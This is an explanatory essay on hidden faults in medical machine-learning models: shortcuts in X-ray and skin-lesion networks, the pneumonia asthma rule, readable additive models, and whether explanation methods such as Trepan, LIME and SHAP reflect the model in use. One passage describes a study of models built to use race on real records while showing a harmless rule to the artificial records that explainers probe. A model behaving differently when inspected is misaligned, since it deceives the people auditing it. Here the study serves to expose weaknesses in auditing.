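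A drop like this shows that something is wrong, but not what it is. DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps and found that the networks often relied on the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. They also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and vice versa. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also changed the markers and the borders.

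They then tested these clues by altering images. Replacing the marker on one negative X-ray with the marker from a positive one raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. In this case, testing on outside data revealed a problem, inspecting the network suggested possible causes, and altering images confirmed them.

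DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing a network on images from other hospitals may not expose all its shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both familiar and unfamiliar images. If men are more likely than women to test positive in both sets of images, a network can use sex as a shortcut and score well on both. The AUC of 0.76 on outside images may therefore overstate how much the network had learned about lungs.

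### Ink around a mole

Dermatologists often mark the skin with ink around a suspicious mole before removing it. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affected a neural network's diagnoses in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. The network was already approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 images. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas without ink, photographed them again with violet ink, and then cropped the marked pictures to remove it.

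| Photographs | Melanomas caught (of 23) | False alarms (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink is the obvious explanation for the 41 extra false alarms, because the moles were the same each time. Winkler and colleagues suspect that melanomas in the training images had ink around them more often than benign moles did. Heat maps also highlighted the ink, but the pen experiment had already exposed the fault. Cropped pictures produced fewer false alarms than pictures that never had ink, so the network may have been reacting to other things around the mole.

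AUC greatly understates this fault. False alarms more than tripled, while AUC fell by less than 0.05. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and although the ink raised the benign moles' scores, they still tended to be lower than the melanomas' scores. Clinical decisions depend on whether a mole's score crosses the threshold for "suspicious", and the ink pushed dozens more benign moles over it.

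Catching all 23 melanomas is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Winkler and colleagues' 95% interval for the share caught extends down to 85.7%.

### The patients inside the average

An overall score mostly reflects performance on the largest groups. A model could miss every case of a form of cancer that accounts for 2% of the total and still catch 98% of cancers. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call the presence of such unlabelled groups *hidden stratification*. They examined a hip fracture detection network that had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of one type, cervical fractures. These made up 13% of the fractures but, by the paper's percentages, about seven of the roughly twelve misses.

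One worrying example concerns pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the chest and can collapse a lung. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a widely copied X-ray model and found that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain. Doctors insert this tube to treat a pneumothorax, so patients who have one have already been diagnosed. The model's overall AUC was 0.87. When the radiologist labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain, the AUC was 0.94 for the 80% of cases with a drain and 0.77 for the rest.

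The model therefore performed worse on patients who might die if nobody noticed their condition than on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. These figures are not entirely consistent. If each comparison used the same healthy X-rays, the overall AUC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. But the gap between the two groups is much larger than this discrepancy.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test cases, but they will miss any group they don't think of. A reviewer can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare group. A program can sort cases into clusters by their internal representation in the network, and people can then examine the clusters with the most errors. This worked for the chest drains, which were present in 17% of the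 high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, but it barely separated the known subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

### Ten models with the same score

The ink and the hospital tokens were misleading patterns in the data, and any model trained on the same images might have picked them up. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different problem, which they call *underspecification*. Training on the same data can produce many models that score equally well but behave differently on new patients.

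The two gene formulas, with weights (3, −2) and (0.5, 0.5), give the same score only when both genes have the same reading. If another hospital's equipment reads the genes as 1 and 3, the first formula gives −3 and the second gives 2. No test on patients like the original ones, whose two readings match, could reveal this disagreement, however many patients it included.

To see whether this happens in medicine, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random numbers that started the last stage of training. Their AUCs were similar on 3,712 ordinary test images. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, the AUCs varied more than the smaller sample could easily explain. Two of the networks gave probabilities that were similarly reliable for all four familiar camera types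 but clearly differed in reliability for the fifth.

A similar experiment with ten skin-disease networks gave weaker results. Accuracy on one of the darker skin types varied more between networks than chance would readily explain, but D'Amour and colleagues call the finding exploratory. The retina result still matters to hospitals, because retraining a model in exactly the same way can produce one with the same test accuracy but different faults. Evidence about how the old version behaved on a new camera may therefore not apply to the new one.

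### Models from 2025 and 2026

The cases above are several years old, and models and image collections have grown since, but the faults still turn up. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that other researchers tested six newer models that learn by matching images to text, and all six did better on chest X-rays with drains than on those without. The paper's own experiment attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, to successive stages of one such model and found shortcut learning there too.

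Some newer systems answer written questions about medical images. The titles of two 2026 papers on these systems give their main findings: *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* and *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. A system that answers correctly without using the image must be relying on something else, such as the wording of the question or how common each diagnosis is. It could do well on test questions and still be of little use to a radiologist.

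*Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* (Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun, 2026) trained five models on American mammograms and tested them on images from China, India and Britain. Every model's AUC fell by between 0.165 and 0.320. With the threshold set so that 95% of women without cancer would be correctly cleared, the models caught 31% to 47% of cancers on the American images but only 11% to 22% on the foreign ones.

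ResNet-50, a general-purpose network, did best on test images from the same source as the training data, with an AUC of 0.867. On the Indian images, two models that had already been trained on large numbers of mammograms did significantly better than ResNet-50. As in Zech and colleagues' experiment, scores on images from the original source were a poor guide to which model would do best on images from elsewhere. These were research models trained on scanned film, so the size of the drop may not apply to commercial products. The drop also does not prove that the models used shortcuts, because cancers may look different on different equipment.

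*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more direct evidence from looking inside three networks trained to classify breast masses, with scores close to the best for their dataset. For many images the networks focused on breast tissue, but for others they gave weight to areas outside the breast, such as fat on the chest wall. The examples don't show how often this leads to a wrong diagnosis.

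Models can also fail more often on particular subgroups of cases. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) found that mammography models were more likely to miss abnormalities involving architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. The difference remained after adjusting for breast density, race and age. Dense tissue affected the rate of false alarms instead.

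Results are more mixed for systems closer to everyday use. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* compared one screening program's results on three makes of machine. Giving each machine its own threshold reduced the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Faults like this are fairly easy to correct once measured.

Even a large accuracy study cannot rule out a serious fault in a subgroup with very few positive cases. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women and found no notable differences between AI and human reading across 29 subgroups. But 25 of those subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases, and one of them, women scanned on Siemens machines, had 35. In that subgroup, the share of cancers detected was 5.7 percentage points lower in the AI arm than in the human arm, with a 95% interval from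 14.3 points lower to no difference.

### How much better testing would catch

Skeptics of inspection can fairly reply that tests exposed most of these faults. Testing on images from Indiana revealed the pneumonia model's fault, testing on skin marked with violet pen revealed the melanoma network's, and testing on images from an unfamiliar camera revealed differences between the retina models. A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by reading a list of errors, without examining the model's weights. The mistake in these cases was relying on one average score from familiar data.

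D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of *stress test* that go further than an ordinary accuracy test. Testers can score subgroups separately, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change one detail of an image and see whether the model's answer changes. A developer could have found the pneumonia model's problem in minutes, without data from an outside hospital, by scoring each source in the test set separately. The model's AUC was 0.931 on pooled data from two sources, but when Zech and colleagues scored them separately, it was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

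Testers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a model. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) examined more than 100 features of breast MRI scans and identified two dominant misleading signals, the scanner's magnetic field strength and the orientation of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect particular shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray collections. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

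The reply works well for faults that somebody can name in advance, such as a change of hospital, scanner or camera, or ink on the skin, but less well when nobody knows what to vary. BIMCV, one of the three clean collections, comes from the same Spanish project that supplied the positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' second dataset. They had combined those images with negatives from another collection, and their networks still found shortcuts. A detector for sharpness and contrast can rule out only those two problems in a dataset, and it cannot rule out problems that arise when the data is later mixed with other data.

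Subgroup tests have a similar weakness, because they depend on what hospitals record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that dividing patients by recorded attributes cannot reveal failures caused by properties of the image signal that are missing from clinical logs. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that a model may fail in groups that don't match the labels its developers have. In mammography, commercial programs usually analyze images that the machine has already processed for human viewing, and *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) notes that many of the factors affecting the programs' output are still unknown.

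Testing on data from other hospitals is also a poor way to detect shortcuts that exist everywhere. Hospitals all over the world treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a model that relies on drains may score well in every one of them. Zech and colleagues raised this possibility in 2018. Scoring the cases with and without drains separately reveals the fault immediately, but someone has to suspect drains first.

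Examining a model can suggest tests that nobody would otherwise have run. DeGrave and colleagues' marker experiment was an ordinary test on altered images, but they ran it because heat maps had drawn their attention to the markers. They conclude that hospitals should require such explanations before using a model, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Examining a model can also leave a good deal unexplained. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) observes that shortcut learning in medical models is well documented from the outside, but its internal mechanism is not.

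The premise holds, though it is weaker than it first appears. Ordinary held-out tests have repeatedly missed dangerous faults, but better tests would have caught most of the known ones. This somewhat overstates the value of testing, because researchers can only report the faults they have found. Any method that counts errors, including a randomised trial, has trouble with rare groups because there may never be enough patients to count. No amount of held-out data will expose a fault when the recorded outcomes are misleading, as they were for a pneumonia model that rated people with asthma as low-risk because doctors had treated them so intensively.

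## How reading a pneumonia model exposed a dangerous error

The second premise is that inspecting a model reveals some faults that tests miss. The best-known evidence comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to help doctors decide which patients to admit to hospital and which to send home with antibiotics. Pneumonia was putting more than 900,000 Americans in hospital each year, and most of them survived. If a model could identify a large group at very low risk, those patients could recover at home, which would be cheaper and usually more comfortable.

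### Eight models and a decision

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of learned model, using the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% of these patients died in hospital. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The 46 features included age, existing illnesses such as asthma and cancer, and findings from physical examinations, blood tests and chest X-rays.

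One of the eight models was a neural network with about 600 weights. Another was a set of rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how the team produced it. One program searched for rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict low risk", and a second program chose which rules to keep. If the rules that applied to a patient gave different predictions, the model added up the strength of the rules for each prediction. If no rule applied, it predicted high risk.

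Ambrosino and colleagues also showed why accuracy was the wrong goal. Their most accurate rule set classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but it classified nearly everyone as low-risk, including 422 people who died. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients classified as low-risk. The researchers produced one rule set that met this standard by treating a missed death as 30 times worse than a false alarm. It classified only 45% of the patients correctly, but of the 1,521 it classified as low-risk, 15 died.

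The eight models' error rates on these patients were within one percentage point of each other. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) puts the neural network's AUC here about 0.02 above logistic regression's. On the project's other dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. That was apparently the dataset of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home, in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). The team still decided that neural networks were too risky to use on patients, and went ahead with logistic regression.

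### The rule about asthma

The reason was a rule that the rule learner produced, as Rich Caruana, a member of the team, recounted in a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. According to the rule, a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble early and get help quickly, and hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients and may send them straight to intensive care. The doctors believed that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients because they got this faster and more intensive care.

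A model trained on such records estimates a patient's risk under the care that similar patients received. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk without that care. In a hypothetical example, 6 of every 100 asthmatics with pneumonia die with the usual treatment, and 20 would die at home. A model that predicts a 6% risk for these patients matches the records. But if a hospital used it to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, 14 more of every 100 asthmatics would die.

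Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that using the project's models for admission decisions required assuming that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They had to assume this because their records covered only hospital patients, and the ideal experiment, assigning patients to hospital or home at random, would have been unethical. Anyone who read about the data could have worried about this assumption, but the asthma rule identified a particular group of patients for whom it was probably false.

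Parts of the story are uncertain. Neither Ambrosino and colleagues nor the 1997 report mentions the asthma rule, so the story depends on what Caruana and colleagues wrote two decades later. The doctors' explanation was an informed guess, and Caruana cites no treatment records that confirm it. Another explanation is possible because the data cover only hospital patients. Doctors may have admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia as a precaution while sending home equally mild patients without asthma. The asthmatics in the records would then have been less ill than the other patients when admitted, and some might have been safe at home. Under either explanation, the low death rate of asthmatics in hospital does not show that they would be safe at home.

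### A model made of graphs

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients in 2015 with a type of model meant to be both accurate and readable. A *generalized additive model* has a separate graph for each feature. To score a patient, the model finds the patient's value on each graph, reads off the height of the curve and adds up the heights. Caruana and colleagues used a version called GA²M, which also has terms for pairs of features:

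log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, and the left side is its *log odds*. The number β₀ sets the average risk, fⱼ is the graph for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is a heat map for features i and j together. Ordinary logistic regression is the special case where every graph is a straight line and there are no pair terms. A curve can show that very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous, which a straight line cannot do.

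An average risk of 10% corresponds to a score of about −2.2. In the pneumonia model, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. If everything else about the patient is average, the score rises to at least −1.2 and the risk to at least 23%.

The training program first builds the single-feature graphs from many small decision trees, then searches for pairs of features that explain the remaining error. The 46 features form 1,035 possible pairs. The researchers kept ten, based on cross-validation, so the finished model has 56 terms. They also trained the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and used the variation in the results to draw error bars on each graph.

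Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of several models on this task and on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many trees voting) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (many trees added up) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
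| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The pneumonia test set had only 451 deaths, so each AUC in that column could be off by about 0.02 either way. This makes the ranking uncertain, but the readable model clearly lost little accuracy. The table has no neural network, but Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) later trained two on the same patient data for *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, and the better one reached 0.822.

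GA²M is much harder to read on the larger task. The hospital's records had 3,956 features, and the model had 4,456 terms, which would take more than 74 hours to read at a minute each. Caruana and colleagues instead showed the six terms that raised the score most for each of three patients. One patient, who had been an inpatient 19 times in the previous year, had a 93% predicted chance of returning. Showing only the top terms explains individual predictions well, but a dangerous term that affects only a few patients could easily go unread.

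### What the graphs showed

The pneumonia model had learned the asthma pattern too, and its graph for asthma made this obvious. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain looked suspicious in the same way, since both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got faster and more aggressive care, and planned to remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed it. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana added heart disease and obstructed airways to the list.

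The team missed these patterns in the 1990s, although it had readable models then. Caruana attributes this to the rule learner producing no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The rule sets were also long, at 90 to 427 rules each. A reader could spot one alarming rule in such a set but not work out what the whole set would do or which patterns it had left out.

Some graphs revealed oddities in the records. The heart-rate graph showed high risk at very low and very high heart rates, and almost no variation in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers then found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range, because the database recorded both normal and missing measurements as zero. 91% of patients had a zero. Caruana and colleagues call this surprising, though the 1997 report, which Caruana co-wrote, explains the coding in a note under a table.

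If a hospital entered a patient's actual heart rate of 80, the model would rely on a part of the graph where it had no training data, and its prediction could be wrong. A test on the original records could not reveal this problem, because the test patients have the same zeros.

The graph for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, shows a lower predicted risk for patients with a value of zero. Caruana and colleagues suggest that a zero probably meant the test wasn't done, because doctors tended not to order it for people who looked healthy. If so, the model was partly relying on doctors' impressions, and its predictions could become less reliable if a hospital changed its testing habits.

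Other problems do not appear in any graph. Cooper and colleagues mention that the records gave each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone would not have all of those findings yet.

### Editing a term

Because the score is a sum, a person can change one term and leave the others alone. Caruana and colleagues say the asthma term can be repaired by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The training program shifts each term's graph to average zero over the training patients, so deleting a term does not raise or lower scores overall.

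Suppose that asthma lowers the score by 0.4. An otherwise average patient with asthma then has a score of −2.6 and a predicted risk of 7%. Deleting the term brings the predicted risk back to 10%, and changing it to add 0.6 makes it 17%. The records can confirm the 7% risk under usual care, but not whether 10% or 17% is closer to the risk at home, so doctors have to choose the new value from what they know about asthma.

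Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training, because other features can take over part of its effect. For example, the pneumonia data also includes wheezing, and a model without an asthma term could treat wheezing patients as low-risk for the same bad reason. He recommends leaving the suspect feature in, letting the model learn the pattern, and then editing the term that contains it.

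After a developer edits the asthma term, some of the pattern may remain in other terms. One of the 46 features is the number of illnesses a patient has, and asthma counts as one of them. Caruana's 2017 slides, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, also note that a model can split an effect in many ways between the graph for a single feature and the heat map for a pair, much as the two gene formulas split one effect differently between two weights. GA²M reduces this problem by putting as much of each effect as it can into the single-feature graphs. The developer should therefore still check the final predictions for real patients with asthma.

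An edited model will probably score slightly worse on the original test set, because the asthmatics in it did tend to survive. A developer who relied only on AUC would therefore reverse the edit.

### Could a test have found it?

Most of the better tests for finding shortcuts would have missed this error. Researchers exposed a fault in an X-ray model by scoring it separately on patients with and without chest drains, but the pneumonia model would have scored well on asthmatics because it was right about how many of them died. The records already came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, and data from more hospitals would not have helped if doctors there also treated asthmatics as high-risk.

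A randomized trial might have found the error, but only after some patients had been harmed, and it could have missed the harm in a group as small as the asthmatics. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues suggested such a trial, which would give a model's predictions to some doctors, chosen at random, and compare their patients with those of other doctors.

A simple test would also have revealed the pattern. The team could have changed "asthma" from no to yes in patients' records and checked whether the predicted risk fell. This is one of D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests, and it works on a neural network as well as on a set of rules. With 46 features, a team could try it on all of them. But the team could not have used the recorded deaths to judge whether the change in the prediction was right. Someone would still have had to compare the model's behaviour with medical knowledge, as the doctors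 did when they heard the rule. For a pattern this simple, that comparison mattered more than being able to read the model itself. A readable model made the comparison easier by showing the pattern to people who had not thought to look for it.

Caruana does not report trying this test on the neural network, so it is only an inference that the network, a famous example of a dangerous opaque model, had learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it "certainly" had. In 2017 Caruana was "pretty sure" in the talk and wrote "probably" in the slides. *VINE* (2019), a paper on visualising opaque models, states as fact that the network would have placed asthmatics lower in the order for treatment. The inference is a good one, since the rules, the logistic regression and later the GA²M all learned the pattern from the project's data. Tan and colleagues had a way to check it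 in 2018, because they turned their networks' behaviour into readable graphs, but their controlled experiments on the pneumonia data concerned blood oxygen and breathing rate.

Caruana and colleagues list several ways to correct the asthma error, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. They still rejected the neural network because they worried that it might also have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get intensive treatment and so look safe to send home. The graphs for chest pain and lung disease later made this worry more credible.

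The project kept working on neural networks, though, and in 2005 Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, again including Caruana, found that a neural network predicted best on the smaller dataset. They estimated how using it would affect costs and quality of care, and concluded that models should predict as well as possible. Their definition of a bad outcome also suited the decision better, because it included severe complications and admission to intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure, as well as death. Some patients whom intensive care had saved would therefore no longer have counted as low-risk.

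### When a surprising pattern is true

The asthma rule accurately described the records, and for some purposes it would be the right rule to use. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that wants to predict its costs. Its customers with asthma will keep getting the usual care, so a model that predicts fewer deaths among them will be more accurate. The same model is dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) attributes the error to the choice of outcome, since deaths under treatment did not represent medical risk. An inspector therefore has to know what the model is for to judge whether the asthma rule is a problem.

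An inspector also needs medical knowledge. Caruana points out that anyone might question the asthma rule, but it took doctors to explain why it could be true and still be harmful. Fewer people would question a lower predicted risk for patients with a history of chest pain.

The same knowledge can lead a reader to remove a true pattern from a model. In the GA²M, predicted risk falls after the age of 100. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues thought this was probably because the data included so few very old patients, but they added that people who reach that age may be unusually hardy. In the later slides, Caruana treats the fall as a problem and fixes it by forcing the curve never to go down. He may well be right, but the pneumonia records are not enough to show whether the fall is real.

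The graph for age and cancer was just as surprising, because it showed the highest risk among the youngest cancer patients. Caruana and colleagues accepted this pattern because it made sense to them that childhood cancers would be especially dangerous. In both cases they judged a pattern partly by whether they could think of a reason for it, and people are good at thinking of reasons. Caruana later recommended a more careful approach, in which data scientists and medical experts investigate odd graphs together and compare them with graphs from other years' data.

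### Words that gave away the answer

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) audited a language model by inspecting it. The model read doctors' notes and predicted whether a patient would go home the day after surgery. The study covered 1,956 planned spine operations at one American hospital, and 438 of the patients went home the next day. For those 438, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery, so that the notes could not describe the discharge itself.

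They then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word in a note raises or lowers the model's prediction. The words and phrases that contributed most included "discharge", its abbreviation "dc", and mentions of leaving soon. Doctors had written their discharge plans in the notes before the patients left. A model that relies on such words largely reproduces a decision a doctor has already made, and it may be of little help before the doctor decides.

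Cho and colleagues replaced these words with a blank marker in the training notes and trained the model again. They left the test notes unchanged.

| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of next-day discharges it predicted | 68% | 57% |
| Share of its next-day predictions that were right | 61% | 66% |
| Average squared error of its probabilities | 0.093 | 0.071 |

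As with asthma, the fault had raised the model's score on an ordinary test, and AUC fell after it was corrected. The new model's probabilities were more accurate, but it missed more of the patients who went home. Cho and colleagues did not compare their method with blanking out random words, so some of the improvement may have come from the blanks themselves. They also acknowledge that some of the words their method removes may express a doctor's sound judgment about a patient's recovery, so the model may lose useful information.

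The audit was also less open-ended than reading the pneumonia graphs. The researchers blanked out a word only if it was both influential and on a list of discharge-related words they had drawn up in advance. This could confirm a suspicion but would miss a clue that nobody suspected. It may have missed one, because the note filter, as the researchers describe it, could keep notes from later days for patients with longer stays. A note from the third day would show that the patient had not gone home on the first. Elsewhere they describe all the notes as coming from the day of surgery, so it is unclear whether the model was ever given such a note.

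These cases show that inspection can find serious faults, but not how often it does. Caruana reports finding similar problems in every new dataset, but nobody can count the problems that readers missed. One way to estimate the success rate is to plant faults. Tan and colleagues did something like this with bicycle rental records. They added one to the rental figure whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, then trained a neural network on the altered records. They found the expected bump in the graph they made from the network, but they knew where to look. An experiment to measure how well doctors find faults would have to give them models with planted errors without telling them where the errors are.

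## Whether an explanation shows the model that is in use

The doctors on the pneumonia project could object to the asthma rule because it was part of the model. A neural network has no rules or graphs to read, so people who want to inspect one usually study something derived from it, such as a small tree that imitates it, a heat map or a list of influential words. Their findings are evidence about the network only if the network works that way. Craven's own method, Trepan, shows this difficulty clearly because it includes a measure of how well the imitation matches the network.

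### A tree grown from a network

Trepan builds a decision tree by questioning a trained network, which it treats as a sealed box that returns an answer for any patient. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, set out the procedure:

1. The network labels every training patient. The tree then learns to predict these labels, right or wrong, and ignores the true diagnoses.
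2. Trepan chooses which branch to extend next. For each branch it estimates the share of all cases that reach the end of it, and multiplies this by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. The branch with the highest product comes first.
3. It gathers at least 1,000 cases that fit the branch. If there are too few real patients, it invents more by drawing a random value for each feature, within the limits set by the questions already asked, and has the network label them.
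4. It looks for the question that best separates the cases the network calls "disease" from those it calls "okay". A question may take the form "are at least two of these three things true?"
5. It closes a branch once it is 95% confident that at least 95% of the cases there get the same answer from the network. It stops altogether at 15 questions.

In ordinary tree learning, the questions near the bottom of the tree depend on the few training patients who reach them. Trepan avoids this problem because it can always invent more patients and run the network on them.

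Craven and Shavlik tested the method on the records of 303 heart patients from Cleveland, using tenfold cross-validation. Fidelity is the share of test patients for whom the tree and the network give the same answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Fidelity to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 84.5% | – |
| Tree from Trepan | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Tree learned directly, with "at least m of n" questions | 74.6% | – |
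| Ordinary tree learned directly (C4.5) | 71.0% | – |

The Trepan trees averaged about 12 questions, against 17 or 18 for the ordinary trees. In his thesis, Craven allowed up to 31 questions and had Trepan use at least 10,000 cases to choose each question. Fidelity rose to 96.0% and accuracy to 83.2%.

A fidelity of 94.1% means that the tree and the network disagreed on roughly 18 of the 303 patients. Since there were only two possible answers, one of the models was right each time they disagreed. The gap in accuracy implies that the network was right for about 13 of these patients and the tree for about 5. The network's whole advantage therefore came from patients for whom the tree gave a different answer, so reading the tree could not reveal anything the network had learned about heart disease that made it more accurate.

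### What 97% fidelity can hide

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to decide which pneumonia patients can go home. Of its last 1,000 patients, 30 had asthma, and the network labelled all 30 low-risk. A Trepan-style tree that does not use asthma as an input labels those 30 high-risk. It matches the network on the other 970 patients, so its fidelity is 97%. A doctor who reads the tree will find it medically sensible and may approve the network, and the hospital will then send the asthmatic patients home.

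Fidelity is zero among asthmatics, but this barely changes the overall figure. Craven measured fidelity on held-out patients partly so that each kind of case would count as often as it occurs. This is right for describing a network's typical behaviour, but it gives a rare group little weight, however badly the network performs on it.

Trepan's way of choosing branches has the same bias. The product in step 2 is the share of all cases that reach the branch and get a different answer from the tree than from the network. The asthmatics can add at most 0.03 to this share. If the tree still disagrees with the network about 50 patients on some other branch, that branch scores 0.05 and comes first, even if the disagreements there are harmless. Trepan may reach its limit of 15 questions before it adds one about asthma.

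Reporting fidelity separately for each group of patients would expose the problem, and so would running the network on a few thousand invented patients with asthma. Both require somebody to think of asthma first. Generating the invented patients also requires care. Craven and Shavlik's program drew each feature separately, so it could produce a patient who has asthma but whose number of illnesses is zero. The network will still produce a prediction for that patient, and the tree will learn from it.

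A hospital could avoid all of this by using the tree instead of the network to make decisions. Fidelity would no longer matter, because doctors would be reading the model in use. On the Cleveland data, this would have lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, or about eight patients in 303, but the tree would still have been far more accurate than one learned directly from the records.

### Scores for a single answer

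Most later methods explain one answer at a time rather than the whole model. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), makes many altered copies of one patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a short weighted sum to the answers, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The weights in the sum are the explanation. LIME is in effect a version of Trepan limited to records similar to one patient's, and its fidelity to the model is also in question.

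SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a formula that game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average one. Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when only the features in the set S have the patient's values and the program fills in the rest from other patients. The score for feature i is the average of

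v(S and i) − v(S)

over every order in which one could reveal the features.

For example, suppose a model uses only asthma and wheezing, and its average predicted risk is 10%. For one patient, the model predicts 7% if only the asthma is known, 9% if only the wheezing is known, and 5% if both are. Revealing asthma first lowers the prediction by 3 points, and revealing it second lowers it by 4, from 9% to 5%. Its score is the average of these changes, −3.5. Wheezing lowers the prediction by 1 point if revealed first and by 2 if revealed second, so its score is −1.5. The two scores add up to −5, the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average.

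A score like −3.5 for asthma would alarm a doctor as much as the original rule did, and Cho and colleagues used SHAP to discover that their discharge model was using doctors' plans. But the exact total can make the scores seem more precise than they are. The division between the two features depends on how the program fills in missing values, so different methods can give different scores for the same patient and model.

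Filling in values also creates records that belong to no real patient. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, using criminal justice data. They built models that judged real records by race but applied a harmless rule to any record that looked artificial. LIME and SHAP test a model largely on artificial records, so their explanations often featured the harmless rule and hid the use of race. A medical developer is unlikely to cheat like this, but the experiment shows that a model can behave differently on the records used to explain it than on those of real patients.

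### Heat maps and whether they describe the network

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map. One way to make one is to cover each part of the image in turn and record how far the network's confidence drops. Another is to calculate how much the answer would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods, does a similar calculation for the coarse patterns that the network detects in one of its later layers, so its maps look like soft blobs.

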